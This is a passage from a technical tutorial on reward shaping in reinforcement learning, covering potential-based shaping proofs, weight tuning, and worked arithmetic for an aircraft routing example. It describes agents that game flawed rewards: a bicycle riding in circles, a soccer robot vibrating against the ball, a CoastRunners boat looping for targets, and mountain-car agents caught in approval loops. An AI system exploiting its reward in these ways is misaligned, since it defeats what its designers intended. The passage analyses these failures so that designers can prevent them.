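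By the same inequality, an agent that finds the policy with the highest undiscounted shaped return cannot give up more true return than it gains in extra shaping reward. No flight here can spend more than 960 steps longer near the track than the direct one. At a weight of 0.001, shaping can therefore reduce the true return by at most 0.96 points, equivalent to about 19 kg of fuel, even if the agent finds a route the designer did not consider. At 0.05 the limit is 48 points, and the last flight in the table loses 20 points by burning an extra 400 kg. This limit is a rougher guide than the break-even weight, but the designer can calculate it without listing alternative flights and can give it to an operator in kilograms of fuel.

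With several shaping terms, the designer has to add their differences before comparing the total with the gap. Two terms that each favour the track by 0.8 points together reverse a gap of 1.5 points, though neither would alone.

### The same flight with discounting

Operators pay for all the fuel a flight burns, so a policy should be judged by undiscounted totals, but the agent usually learns from discounted ones. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward of 10 for arriving at step 200 is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 1.3, at the start of the flight. A reward of 0.05 per step that continues forever is worth 5. Fuel offsets half of that, which leaves 2.5 for an aircraft that loiters indefinitely.

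The direct flight has a discounted fuel penalty of 2.2, so its true return from the start is about −0.8. Even if its 40 steps near the track come first, when they count most, shaping raises the return only to about 0.8, which is well below the return from loitering.

However, flying along the track gives an even higher return, about 3.0, because the aircraft collects the same stream for 260 steps and then the arrival reward. The agent makes a new choice at every step. One step from the exit, it leaves because the immediate reward of 10 exceeds the 2.5 it would get from an endless stream. It would keep loitering there only if the profit per step times the effective horizon exceeded 10, which requires a weight above 0.125. Without discounting, a weight of 0.025 was enough to make the agent delay.

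Discounting also raises the break-even weight between the two sensible routes from 0.0068 to between 0.009 and 0.013, depending on when the direct flight passes near the track. The difference in true return falls by about half, but the difference in shaping falls further because much of it arrives late. Discounting therefore does not always favour the shaping term. It weakens long streams of small rewards as well as a distant terminal reward, so the designer has to calculate both effects for the policies in question.

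### Loops that collect progress again

The best-known loop is that of the bicycle mentioned earlier. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded it for progress but did not penalise it for retreat. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to the passage Klassen (2016) quotes from them in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

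Suppose the reward was proportional to the distance gained toward the goal. On each lap, the bicycle gets closer to a distant goal by roughly the diameter of the circle, 40 to 100 metres, and then moves the same distance away without penalty. If the goal is a kilometre away, 10 to 25 laps give as much reward as riding there, and the agent can keep circling to collect more.

Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a row of four positions with a goal beyond the last one. Every ordinary move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction, so a step forward now earns 2 while a step back still earns −1. Going straight to the goal earns three forward steps at 2 each plus 100, or 106. Stepping forward and back earns 1 each time, so after 107 repetitions the agent has more than it would get by going straight to the goal, and it can continue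 indefinitely. If there is a step limit, the agent does best by stepping back and forth until it has just enough moves left to reach the goal and collect the 100.

A smaller bonus would have avoided this. The forward and backward moves carry a total penalty of 2 in the original task, so the loop gives a net gain only if the bonus is above 2. With a bonus of 1.5, each forward step still gives a net reward of 0.5 for the agent to learn from, but each lap loses 0.5. If the rewards and penalties over one lap add up to more than zero, an unlimited number of undiscounted laps will outweigh any terminal reward. Potential-based shaping, covered in the next section, makes the shaping rewards themselves cancel around every loop.

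Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), attribute the bicycle's circling to a different reward, a bonus for balancing that could add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may then do better by continuing to circle. Randløv and Alstrøm's wording supports the explanation based on progress, but both mechanisms are plausible, and they need different remedies. A penalty for moving away from the goal would remove the net gain from circling to collect progress rewards, but it would leave a balancing bonus unchanged. A designer who sees an agent going in circles therefore has to add up the reward terms to find out which one is causing it.

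### Evidence that the discount factor matters

People who reward an agent by hand create loops too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents whose trainers pressed one key for approval (worth 1) and another for disapproval (worth −1). They found that 45 of 46 trainers in two earlier experiments had given more positive reward than negative. If approval outweighs disapproval in general, it probably does so around at least one loop. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. They point out that at $\gamma = 0.99$, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may be more than any path to the goal.

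This is myopic reward design carried out live. The trainer judges whether the last action looked good, and the agent adds up the judgements.

To test the idea, Knox and Stone used the mountain car task, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills before it can reach the top of one. They took 19 models, each trained to predict one person's rewards, and trained new agents to maximise the predicted rewards at discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent trained for 4,000 episodes, each ending after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

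At $\gamma = 1$, the car used up all 400 steps in every one of the last 500 episodes with all 19 models, which is the worst possible result. The same happened with 18 of the models at $\gamma = 0.99$. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at $\gamma = 1$, and all five were going round in loops. For every model, the agent collected more predicted approval per episode at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$, so the poor results did not come from a failure to learn what the trainers rewarded.

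The learning curves at $\gamma = 1$ clearly show drift. The cars performed well at first, for varying lengths of time, and then their scores quickly fell to the worst value. A designer who had stopped training early would have concluded that the reward worked.

Knox and Stone note that their trainers had originally taught agents that considered only the immediate reward, and might have pressed the keys differently for agents that looked further ahead. They therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained an agent on a small grid at the discount factor under test. From the two experiments, they concluded that human reward needs a low discount factor in tasks with a goal. A low discount factor suits rewards that already indicate the right action at each step, but it would not suit the aircraft, because the agent would give almost no weight to an exit 200 steps away.

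### Contacts and targets that pay more than once

An agent that can repeat the rewarded event on the spot does not need to travel in a loop. Parr describes a soccer robot whose designers added a reward for getting the ball to help it learn to score goals. The robot learned to "vibrate" against the ball, touching it continually without trying to score. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) brought the case into the reinforcement learning literature and traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that are not potential-based.

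The story is usually told without numbers, so suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each touch of the ball gives 0.01. A robot that dribbles forward with 20 touches and scores gets a return of 1.2. A robot that touches the ball on every other step of a 1,000-step episode, without scoring, gets 5. The second robot gets the higher return whenever a touch is worth more than 1/480, or about 0.002. The designer was right that a team needs the ball to score, but the reward counted touches, and there is almost no limit to how many a robot can make.

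The boat-racing game CoastRunners has the same feature, with targets in place of the ball. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared after each hit. The agent turned in a large circle, timing its laps to hit the targets as they came back. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

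If the targets had not reappeared, the agent would have run out of points in the lagoon and had to go further along the course for more. The number of times an agent can collect a reward therefore matters as much as the reward's size, and a designer can often work out a limit on that number from the simulator's rules.

The boat race is only partly an example of shaping, because the reward also lacked a separate term for finishing. OpenAI trained on the game's score alone, assuming that it reflected the aim of finishing the race. For finishing to yield the higher return, a finishing bonus would have had to exceed the points available from targets in the lagoon during the rest of the episode.

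OpenAI suggested, among other things, having people evaluate the agent, and thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to prevent the circling. The mountain car results do not contradict this, but they suggest that the form of the feedback matters. Someone who rates a whole race can see that the boat never finished, while someone who presses a key for every good-looking turn may train the boat into another loop.

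### Ending early and stalling

Agents can also exploit the length of the episode. If an agent loses points at every step, it can lose fewer by ending the episode early, even in failure. The aircraft example has this problem before any shaping is added. Suppose the aircraft can leave through the side of the airspace after 20 steps, which ends the episode without an arrival reward or a penalty for leaving. It loses 0.5 points for fuel.

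An untrained agent that has never found the exit compares this early departure with wandering for 1,000 steps, which incurs a total penalty of 25. Leaving early gives a much higher return than wandering, and an agent that always leaves after 20 steps has little chance of discovering the exit. Without discounting, the direct flight still has the highest return, 5.0, so the failure comes from learning rather than from the reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the early departure is worth about −0.46 and the direct flight about −0.83, so the reward itself favors the early departure and even a perfect learner would leave through the side.

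A penalty of 0.5 for leaving wrongly would restore the right order between those two flights at $\gamma = 0.99$. It would do little for the untrained agent, which would still lose only 1 point by leaving, compared with 25 otherwise. Reversing that comparison would take a penalty above 24.5, and penalties that heavy can create the reluctance to move that the driving researchers worried about.

Stalling is the opposite problem. If the agent's net reward is positive at every step, for example because of a survival bonus, arriving at the goal ends that stream of reward. In the simplest case, the agent can wait safely beside the goal. It should then finish at once if the arrival reward is greater than the net reward per step times the effective horizon, and wait forever if it is smaller. With an arrival reward of 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is a net reward of 0.1 per step. Without discounting,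 any positive net reward per step makes it worth waiting until just before the time limit.

A designer can turn one problem into the other by changing a single constant. Subtracting a time penalty of 0.06 per step from the shaped aircraft reward would change the net reward near the track from 0.025 per step to −0.035. The aircraft would stop loitering, but it would also have a stronger incentive to leave through the side.

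The incentive to survive can distort how an agent performs a task even when the agent still attempts it. In the humanoid experiments, the robot's episode ended with a 100-point penalty if it fell over or collided with itself. Robots trained without shaping tended to run with their legs turned inwards. Jeon and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that this stance gave more sideways stability, which helped the robot avoid ending episodes early at the start of training. The habit persisted after the robot could run, and it seemed to hinder fast turns. Both versions of their shaping corrected it. Because the problem arose without shaping, there is reason to run the same arithmetic on the unshaped reward.

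### Which policies to compare

The arithmetic is simple, but its usefulness depends on which policies the designer includes. For the aircraft, a useful list contains the intended behaviour (flying direct), the behaviour that would maximise each shaping term on its own (circling over the track), the fastest way to end the episode (leaving through the side), and the safest way to prolong it (circling wherever fuel burn is lowest). The designer can write each policy as a short script, run it in the simulator and record each term's discounted and undiscounted totals. This also catches coding mistakes, such as a bonus added at every step instead of once.

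Small differences in ordinary-looking behaviour deserve the most attention. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests that trial-and-error design kept blatant loops out of the driving papers. It also suggests that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, so they could miss behaviour that takes longer to appear, as it did in some of the mountain car runs. An aircraft that follows its reference track to the right exit also looks well behaved, and a recording of the flight would not show that it burned 30 kg more fuel than necessary unless someone had calculated how much the direct route would have burned.

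## Choosing a shaping form that leaves the best policy unchanged

To find a safe weight for the track bonus, the aircraft's designer had to check it against every flight the agent might learn. Potential-based shaping makes that check unnecessary because it changes the return of all flights that start from the same point by the same amount.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer first chooses a potential, $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that is higher the closer the state seems to success. Each time the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the true reward plus

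$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the learner's own discount factor. The agent gains points by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses them by moving back. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the optimal policies for the shaped reward are exactly those for the true reward, whatever potential the designer picks.

One way to prove it is to add up the shaping rewards over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

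$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

The first bracket adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the next subtracts it. Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way, which leaves

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot affect $\Phi(s_0)$, because the episode starts in $s_0$. If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping therefore shifts every return from that start by the same constant. In a task that never ends, the factor $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero and removes the last potential, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The cancellation happens in every episode, so it also holds on average when wind or traffic makes the outcome random.

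The constant shift preserves the order of all policies. As Klassen points out, a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward therefore falls short of optimal by the same amount under the true reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping term without the potential-based form makes a worse policy optimal in some tasks. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result by showing that only potential-based additive terms are safe even across a much smaller range of tasks. A designer who knows the particular task has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. For example, a very small track bonus leaves the direct flight best, but only because of the specific numbers in that example.

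### Why the final potential must be zero

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how nonzero potentials at terminal states can change the best policy. In its example, an agent can end the episode in either of two states. The first has no reward and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a potential of zero, its shaped reward is $1000\gamma$ for ending in the first state and $100 + 10\gamma$ for ending in the second. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.1, the agent therefore prefers the state with no reward.

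An earlier remedy omitted the shaping reward on the last step. The sum of the shaping rewards then depends on the potential of the next-to-last state, so the same problem can arise there. Grześ keeps the last shaping reward but sets the potential of the final state to zero, so the last step cancels whatever the agent has gained from shaping.

The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode. The state in which time runs out counts as final for that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in others. Some training programs instead treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the return the agent would have collected afterward. In that case the episode has not really ended, so the state should keep its potential.

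### The two routes again

Suppose the aircraft starts 120 nautical miles from its exit and flies 0.6 miles per step, so that the direct flight takes 200 steps as before. Let $d$ be the distance remaining and set

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{d}{24}$$

The potential is −5 at the start and zero at the exit. Without discounting, shaping adds $0 - (-5) = 5$ points to every flight.

| Flight | True return | With the track bonus | With the potential |
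|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Along the track | 3.5 | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Loiter near the track, never arrive | −25 | 25 | −20 |
| Loiter near the track, arrive at the last step | −15 | 35 | −10 |

The flights return to their true order, with the direct flight again leading by 1.5 points. Doubling the potential would add 10 points to every flight and leave that lead unchanged.

The agent still gets useful feedback at every step. A step straight towards the exit has a net reward of 0, because the shaping reward of 0.025 cancels the fuel penalty. The net reward is −0.025 for a step that brings the aircraft no closer and −0.05 for a step directly away.

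Because the potential is set to zero at the end, an aircraft that leaves through the side of the airspace, still about 120 miles from its exit, goes from a potential of −5 to zero and gains 5 points on its last step. This does not affect the ranking, because every other flight gains 5 points too, but an untrained agent receives a sudden reward for leaving.

The designer can avoid this by adding a constant to the potential everywhere except in final states. With $\Phi(s) = 10 - d/24$, the potential starts at 5 and every return falls by 5. The direct flight then scores 0, the track scores −1.5, and leaving through the side scores −5.5, so each score gives the points lost compared with the best flight.

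This version works well because $10 - d/24$ is the true return from flying direct from that position. Klassen notes that a potential equal to the best achievable return makes learning easy, because the best action at each step is the one with the highest immediate shaped reward. A designer who knew that potential exactly would already have solved the task, so in practice designers estimate it. Ng, Harada and Russell did this for a grid on which moves in the chosen direction succeed 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps remaining, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

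### Progress rewards that nearly qualify

Many designers write a progress reward more simply, as the old distance minus the new one. Without discounting, this is potential-based, apart from the zero potential it needs in every final state. With discounting, it differs slightly:

$$d - d' = \big(d - \gamma d'\big) - (1-\gamma)\,d'$$

The bracket is the potential-based term for $\Phi = -d$. The remaining term is a penalty at every step, proportional to the distance still to go. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that moves one unit closer and then one unit back gains 1 and loses 0.99 after discounting, so it earns 0.01 per cycle. Repeating the cycle forever is worth about 0.5, which is less than the 1 point for moving closer and staying there.

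The loop is therefore a minor problem, but the distance penalty can matter more. With a weight of 1/24 per mile, an aircraft 120 miles out loses 0.05 points per step to the distance penalty, twice what it loses to the fuel penalty. An agent that controlled its own speed might burn extra fuel to get closer sooner.

In the aircraft example, the plain progress reward's flaw also has a benefit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, leaving through the side after 20 steps had a higher true return (−0.46) than flying direct to the exit (−0.83). Potential-based shaping adds 5 to both returns and so preserves this unwanted order. A plain progress reward cancels the direct flight's fuel penalty, raising its return to 1.3, and adds almost nothing to the flight that leaves through the side, so the agent prefers to fly to the exit. A penalty for leaving anywhere other than the exit would also make the agent prefer the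 exit, and the operator could see that penalty in the true reward.

Rewarding approach without penalising retreat is a much larger mistake. The same cycle then earns the full 1 point, a hundred times as much, which is why the bicycle rode in circles. For the aircraft, the fuel penalty for two steps is 0.05 points, and one step of approach covers 0.6 miles. Without discounting, flying back and forth therefore gains more reward than it loses at any weight above 0.083 points per mile, which is only twice the weight used here.

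Plain progress rewards are still used. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained drones to race through gates on tracks they had never flown. One controller, which receives the positions of the next gates, earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the next gate and loses 1 for each metre it moves away. It also earns up to 1 point for passing through a gate and loses 4 for a crash. It succeeded on 69.8% of unseen tracks. In a race, getting closer sooner is nearly the goal, so the small penalty on distance probably does little harm.

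A controller that steers by camera uses a different progress term, with a weight of 0.8. The researchers multiply the reward for approaching a gate by a number between 0 and 1, which is higher the more squarely the camera faces the gate, but they don't reduce the penalty for retreating. Flying back and forth therefore gains nothing beyond the small effect of discounting. However, the total progress reward is no longer fixed. A drone that approaches from 10 metres away with perfect alignment collects 8 points, and one whose alignment averages 0.7 collects 5.6. The 2.4-point gap is more than half the 4 points for passing through the gate, so the agent may prefer a slower line that keeps the gate in view. The researchers wanted to encourage this because the drone needs to see the gates, but they would need the break-even calculation to know how much speed the drone loses.

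When a task has several targets, a potential based on distance can penalise the agent for reaching one. If the potential were minus the distance to the next gate, it would drop as soon as the drone passed one gate and the next became its target. With gates 10 metres apart, the drone would lose 10 points. Green and colleagues presumably avoid this drop by measuring the old and new distances to the same gate. For a similar task, in which an agent collects numbered flags in order, Ng, Harada and Russell used a potential that rises with the number of flags collected. In a race, a potential equal to minus the total distance left through the remaining gates would also avoid the drop.

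### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping preserves any mistakes in the true reward. If the true reward left out fuel, the direct flight and the track would both return 10 without discounting and would remain tied under any potential.

The designer cannot add fuel use as an objective through the potential. If the potential were minus the fuel burned so far, the agent would lose points throughout the flight and get them all back on the last step, when the potential returns to zero. Any outcome the operator cares about therefore has to be in the true reward.

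The theorem also concerns optimal policies, but training stops after a limited number of steps, often well short of the optimum. Two potentials with the same optimal policy can therefore leave an agent behaving very differently when training ends. Suppose closed airspace lies between the aircraft and its exit. A potential based on straight-line distance rewards the agent for flying towards the boundary and penalises it for turning back to go round. Going round is still the best policy, but the agent may take longer to find it than it would without shaping.

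### Shaping as a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why the method is safe and how it can slow learning. The proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values, estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. After each step, the algorithm computes the error in one estimate and corrects part of it.

Compare two learners. One receives potential-based shaping. The other receives none, but its designer has added $\Phi(s)$ to the initial Q-values of every action in state $s$. Writing $Q$ for the shaped learner's estimates, its error after a step with true reward $r$ is

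$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The unshaped learner's estimates are higher by the potential, so its error is

$$r + \gamma\Big(\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\Big) - \Big(Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\Big)$$

These are the same expression in a different order. Given the same experience, both learners make the same corrections, so their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$. That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action looks best. It also does not affect the usual ways of exploring, such as taking that action most of the time and a random one otherwise.

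Potential-based shaping is therefore equivalent to setting the initial value estimates, at least for this kind of learner. Sutton and Barto advise putting the designer's knowledge directly into those estimates, which is simpler and gives the same result. Wiewiora recommends this whenever the learner stores its values in a table.

Wiewiora cites results showing that, when an agent has to reach a goal, the time it takes to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial values are too low. But the time grows only polynomially if the values are too high and the task is deterministic, because the agent tries each overvalued action and then turns to others.

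For the aircraft, a learner that starts with all its values at zero and uses $\Phi = -d/24$ behaves like an unshaped learner that expects a return of −5 from the start. The best flight returns 5, so this estimate is 10 too low, and adding 10 to the potential corrects it. The constant doesn't change the optimal policy, but it may determine whether the learner finds that policy in time.

Wiewiora extends the result to related algorithms that also learn values step by step, but leaves open whether it holds for tasks with continuous states. The equivalence is a useful guide for agents that use neural networks, but it isn't proven for them.

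### A running robot

In the humanoid experiments, Jeon and colleagues tested shaping on a harder task. They trained one group of robots without shaping, one with ordinary shaping, and one with the same shaping terms used as potentials, so the shaping terms rewarded the third group only for improving their posture, body height and leg alignment. The researchers trained ten agents per reward and compared them on the original reward alone.

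Agents trained with potential-based shaping reached a higher return sooner, but the researchers call the improvement marginal. Their final returns also varied less across the ten runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for ordinary shaping and 2.0 for no shaping.

The two kinds of shaping differed more clearly in their sensitivity to the weights. The researchers varied the weight of one shaping term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Agents with potential-based terms performed about equally well across the range. With ordinary shaping, large weights made the agents sacrifice the original reward. The term for upright posture reduced it most, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, ordinary shaping held the robot's average height at 0.596 metres, close to the target of 0.60, whereas the robot averaged 0.639 metres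 with potential-based shaping.

The guarantee did not hold exactly for these agents, because the researchers set $\gamma$ to 1 in the shaping term while the learner kept 0.99. They had found that including $\gamma$ in the shaping term made training unstable. A possible reason is that the exact form penalises or rewards standing still, depending on the sign of the potential. The robot's potential was positive, so it would lose 1% of that potential at every step while holding a perfect posture. The aircraft's potential, $\Phi = -d/24$, is negative, so an aircraft circling 120 miles from its exit would gain 0.05 per step. These amounts cancel out over a whole episode, but they can mislead a learner that works from short fragments, and the robot's learner used fragments of only 24 steps.

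Arithmetic suggests that the change did little harm to invariance:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 in the shaping term is equivalent to using exact potential-based shaping and adding 1% of the ordinary shaping reward. The tuned weight on each potential was 1, so at ten times that weight the robot effectively received the ordinary posture reward with a weight of 0.1. The ordinary version had a tuned weight of 5 and a maximum of 50. This small effective weight probably accounts for much of the robustness. The result comes from one simulated robot and one algorithm, but the mechanism does not depend on either.

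### Planning problems

Newer evidence on learning speed is no more encouraging. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) compared nine training signals on puzzles from a 2023 planning competition, such as stacking blocks or routing deliveries. They kept the learning algorithm and network fixed and trained three times with each signal. Networks trained with a reward given only at the end, for the number of goals achieved, solved 40.4% of the problems on average. Adding a potential based on an estimate of the remaining work raised this to 41.6%. The potential raised results by more than a percentage point on four of the nine kinds of puzzle, with the largest gain on block stacking, from 62.9% to 70.2%. It changed results on two others by less than half a point and lowered them on the remaining three by 1.1 to 1.9 points.

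The potential-based agents also often produced much longer plans than agents trained with other rewards. The final reward counts goals but not steps, so without discounting a plan of 50 steps and one of 500 can be equally good. Shaping cannot make the shorter plan better, for the same reason that it cannot supply a missing fuel term. It can still influence which of the equally good plans the agent finds in a limited training run, and here it seems to have led to longer ones.

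The study also included two progress rewards. The first gave the increase in the number of goals achieved at each step. Without discounting, these increases add up to the final number minus the starting number, so the return ranks complete plans in the same order as the final reward. Agents trained with it solved 39.5%, close to the 40.4% for the final reward. The second divided each increase by the number of goals already achieved. An agent that goes from one goal to two then gains 1 and loses only 0.5 by undoing the second, so it can profit from repeating the cycle. Agents trained with this reward solved 28.1%. Shuhailo and colleagues did not test whether such loops caused the poor result, but a designer could have found the loop by calculating the rewards by hand.

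All of these figures come from one algorithm, and the researchers warn against generalising to other planning problems. The figures and the robot results suggest that the main reasons to choose potential-based shaping are its safety and easier tuning, with faster learning a possible extra benefit.

### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, but many systems update it as the agent learns, for example by basing it on the agent's own value estimates. Suppose an agent gains 4 points by entering a state with a potential of 4, and an update then lowers that potential to 3. Ignoring discounting, the agent loses only 3 points when it leaves, so it keeps 1 unearned point.

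The solution is to subtract the potential that applied when the agent arrived. In Bahrpeyma's notation, with $k$ numbering the versions of the potential,

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

Over an episode, the intermediate potentials then cancel as before, and only the first and last remain. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko established this extension in 2012. Bahrpeyma's August 2026 survey sorts methods by how they alter the task reward, which determines whether the guarantee can apply.

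| Method | Effect on the task reward | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential revised in the form above | Adds to it | Yes |
| Fixed potential that depends on the current step of a plan | Adds to it | Yes, if the state includes the plan step |
| Changing bonus without the potential-based form | Adds to it | Not in general |
| Learned reward model or generated reward program | Replaces it | No, unless the designer proves a link to the original reward |
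| Spreading a fixed episode score over the steps | Reassigns it | No, although the episode total stays the same |
| Changes to exploration or to the order of training tasks | None | Not relevant |

One common type of changing bonus rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. These bonuses shrink as the agent explores, but while they last they can draw it away from the task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for converting them into a potential-based form that preserves the optimal policies. In two small grid tasks, the conversion stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

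Even a correct shaping formula can produce outdated rewards if the potential changes during training. Many learners store past steps and train on them repeatedly, so a stored reward may contain an old version of the potential while the learner's estimates reflect a newer one. Bahrpeyma finds little theory on how changing potentials interact with stored experience or with neural-network value estimates. A designer can avoid the mismatch by fixing the potential before training. If the potential has to change, the designer can reduce the mismatch by storing the true reward separately and recomputing the shaping term, with consistent versions of the potential, each time the learner reuses a step.

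## Tuning the weights

A designer who adds a shaping term has to choose its weight, and most do so by trial and error. They choose some terms, guess the weights, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust whatever looks wrong and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. The driving teams described earlier worked the same way.

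Tuning the weights by watching replays builds the designer's taste into the reward. If the aircraft weaves along its track, for example, the designer raises the weight on the centreline term until the flights look tidy. Replays show weaving but not fuel use, so the designer fixes the weaving and overlooks the fuel. The final weights may also suit only the algorithm, discount factor and training length used for the agents the designer watched.

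### A small world for studying rewards

Booth and colleagues studied this process in Hungry Thirsty, a simulated world that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves one square, eats, or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

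The objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Every reward in the study depends only on hunger and thirst, so it consists of four numbers, for being

1. hungry and thirsty,
2. hungry but not thirsty,
3. fed but thirsty,
4. fed and not thirsty.

The true reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Quenching thirst is only a means to eating, so any points for it are shaping.

### Rankings that change with the algorithm

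The researchers gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped the combinations that plainly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each, using Q-learning for 2,000 episodes, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed across all of training. They then repeated this with other settings and compared the rankings.

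They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which checks every pair of rewards. It is 1 if both rankings put every pair in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if as many pairs agree as disagree. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that a reward that beat another at 0.99 had only about a 54% chance of beating it at 0.8. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a tau of 0.11.

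The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] shows how large the differences can be. The researchers trained another 1,000 agents with this reward at each of two discount factors. At 0.8, agents averaged between about 87,000 and 102,000 fed steps out of a possible 400,000. At 0.99, they averaged between 5,000 and 20,000.

Neural-network algorithms take too long to train on thousands of rewards, so the researchers tested them on 107 rewards that people wrote during the second part of the study. All 107 led to the right behaviour in easy layouts. The researchers compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN). PPO and A2C agreed somewhat, with a tau of 0.25, while the other five pairings ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 was the true reward, with no shaping.

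Some of the disagreement may be chance, because ten runs are too few to reliably rank thousands of rewards that perform about equally well. The totals also favour fast learning, so a reward that produces excellent behaviour slowly ranks low. But the larger retests confirmed that some rewards work well in one set-up and badly in another. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats an alternative in the set-up where the designer tuned it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of set-ups.

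An operator who will only use one algorithm may not mind this. It becomes a problem when someone upgrades the algorithm but keeps the old weights, or compares two algorithms using a reward tuned for one of them.

### How thirty people wrote a reward

In the second part of the study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning had an hour to produce the best agent they could. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud as they worked. The first 12 struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4-by-4 grid.

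Any of the available algorithms could learn from the true reward, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. They tried about four rewards each on average. The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the true reward did. It did for 83% of participants when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when the two were as far apart as possible.

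The transcripts suggest why. In them, 83% of people chose their reward values by considering how good each state was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might visit some states more often than others. This is direct evidence that people who knew the algorithm maximises a sum still designed rewards myopically.

One of them, P25, reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. P25 therefore chose the reward values [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Each number looks sensible, but the policy that maximizes this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

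To see why, put food and water nine moves apart, the greatest distance on the smaller grid. The agent starts at the water and walks to the food. Suppose it arrives before getting thirsty. With a 10% chance of thirst at each step, it can expect nine meals without thirst, then one that leaves it fed but thirsty. It then has to walk back to the water.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
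| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 2.7 |
| Eat while not thirsty | 9 | 9.0 |
| Eat and become thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | **2.65** |
| **Stay and drink instead** | **29** | **8.7** |

Drinking earns more than three times as much, if each drink prevents thirst for that step. The table also overstates the value of the trip, because the agent has only a 39% chance of covering nine squares without getting thirsty, and if it fails, it walks back without eating. Given those failures, P25 would have had to lower the 0.3 to about −0.3 before eating became the better choice in this layout. Over a full episode, drinking earns 60 points without the agent ever eating.

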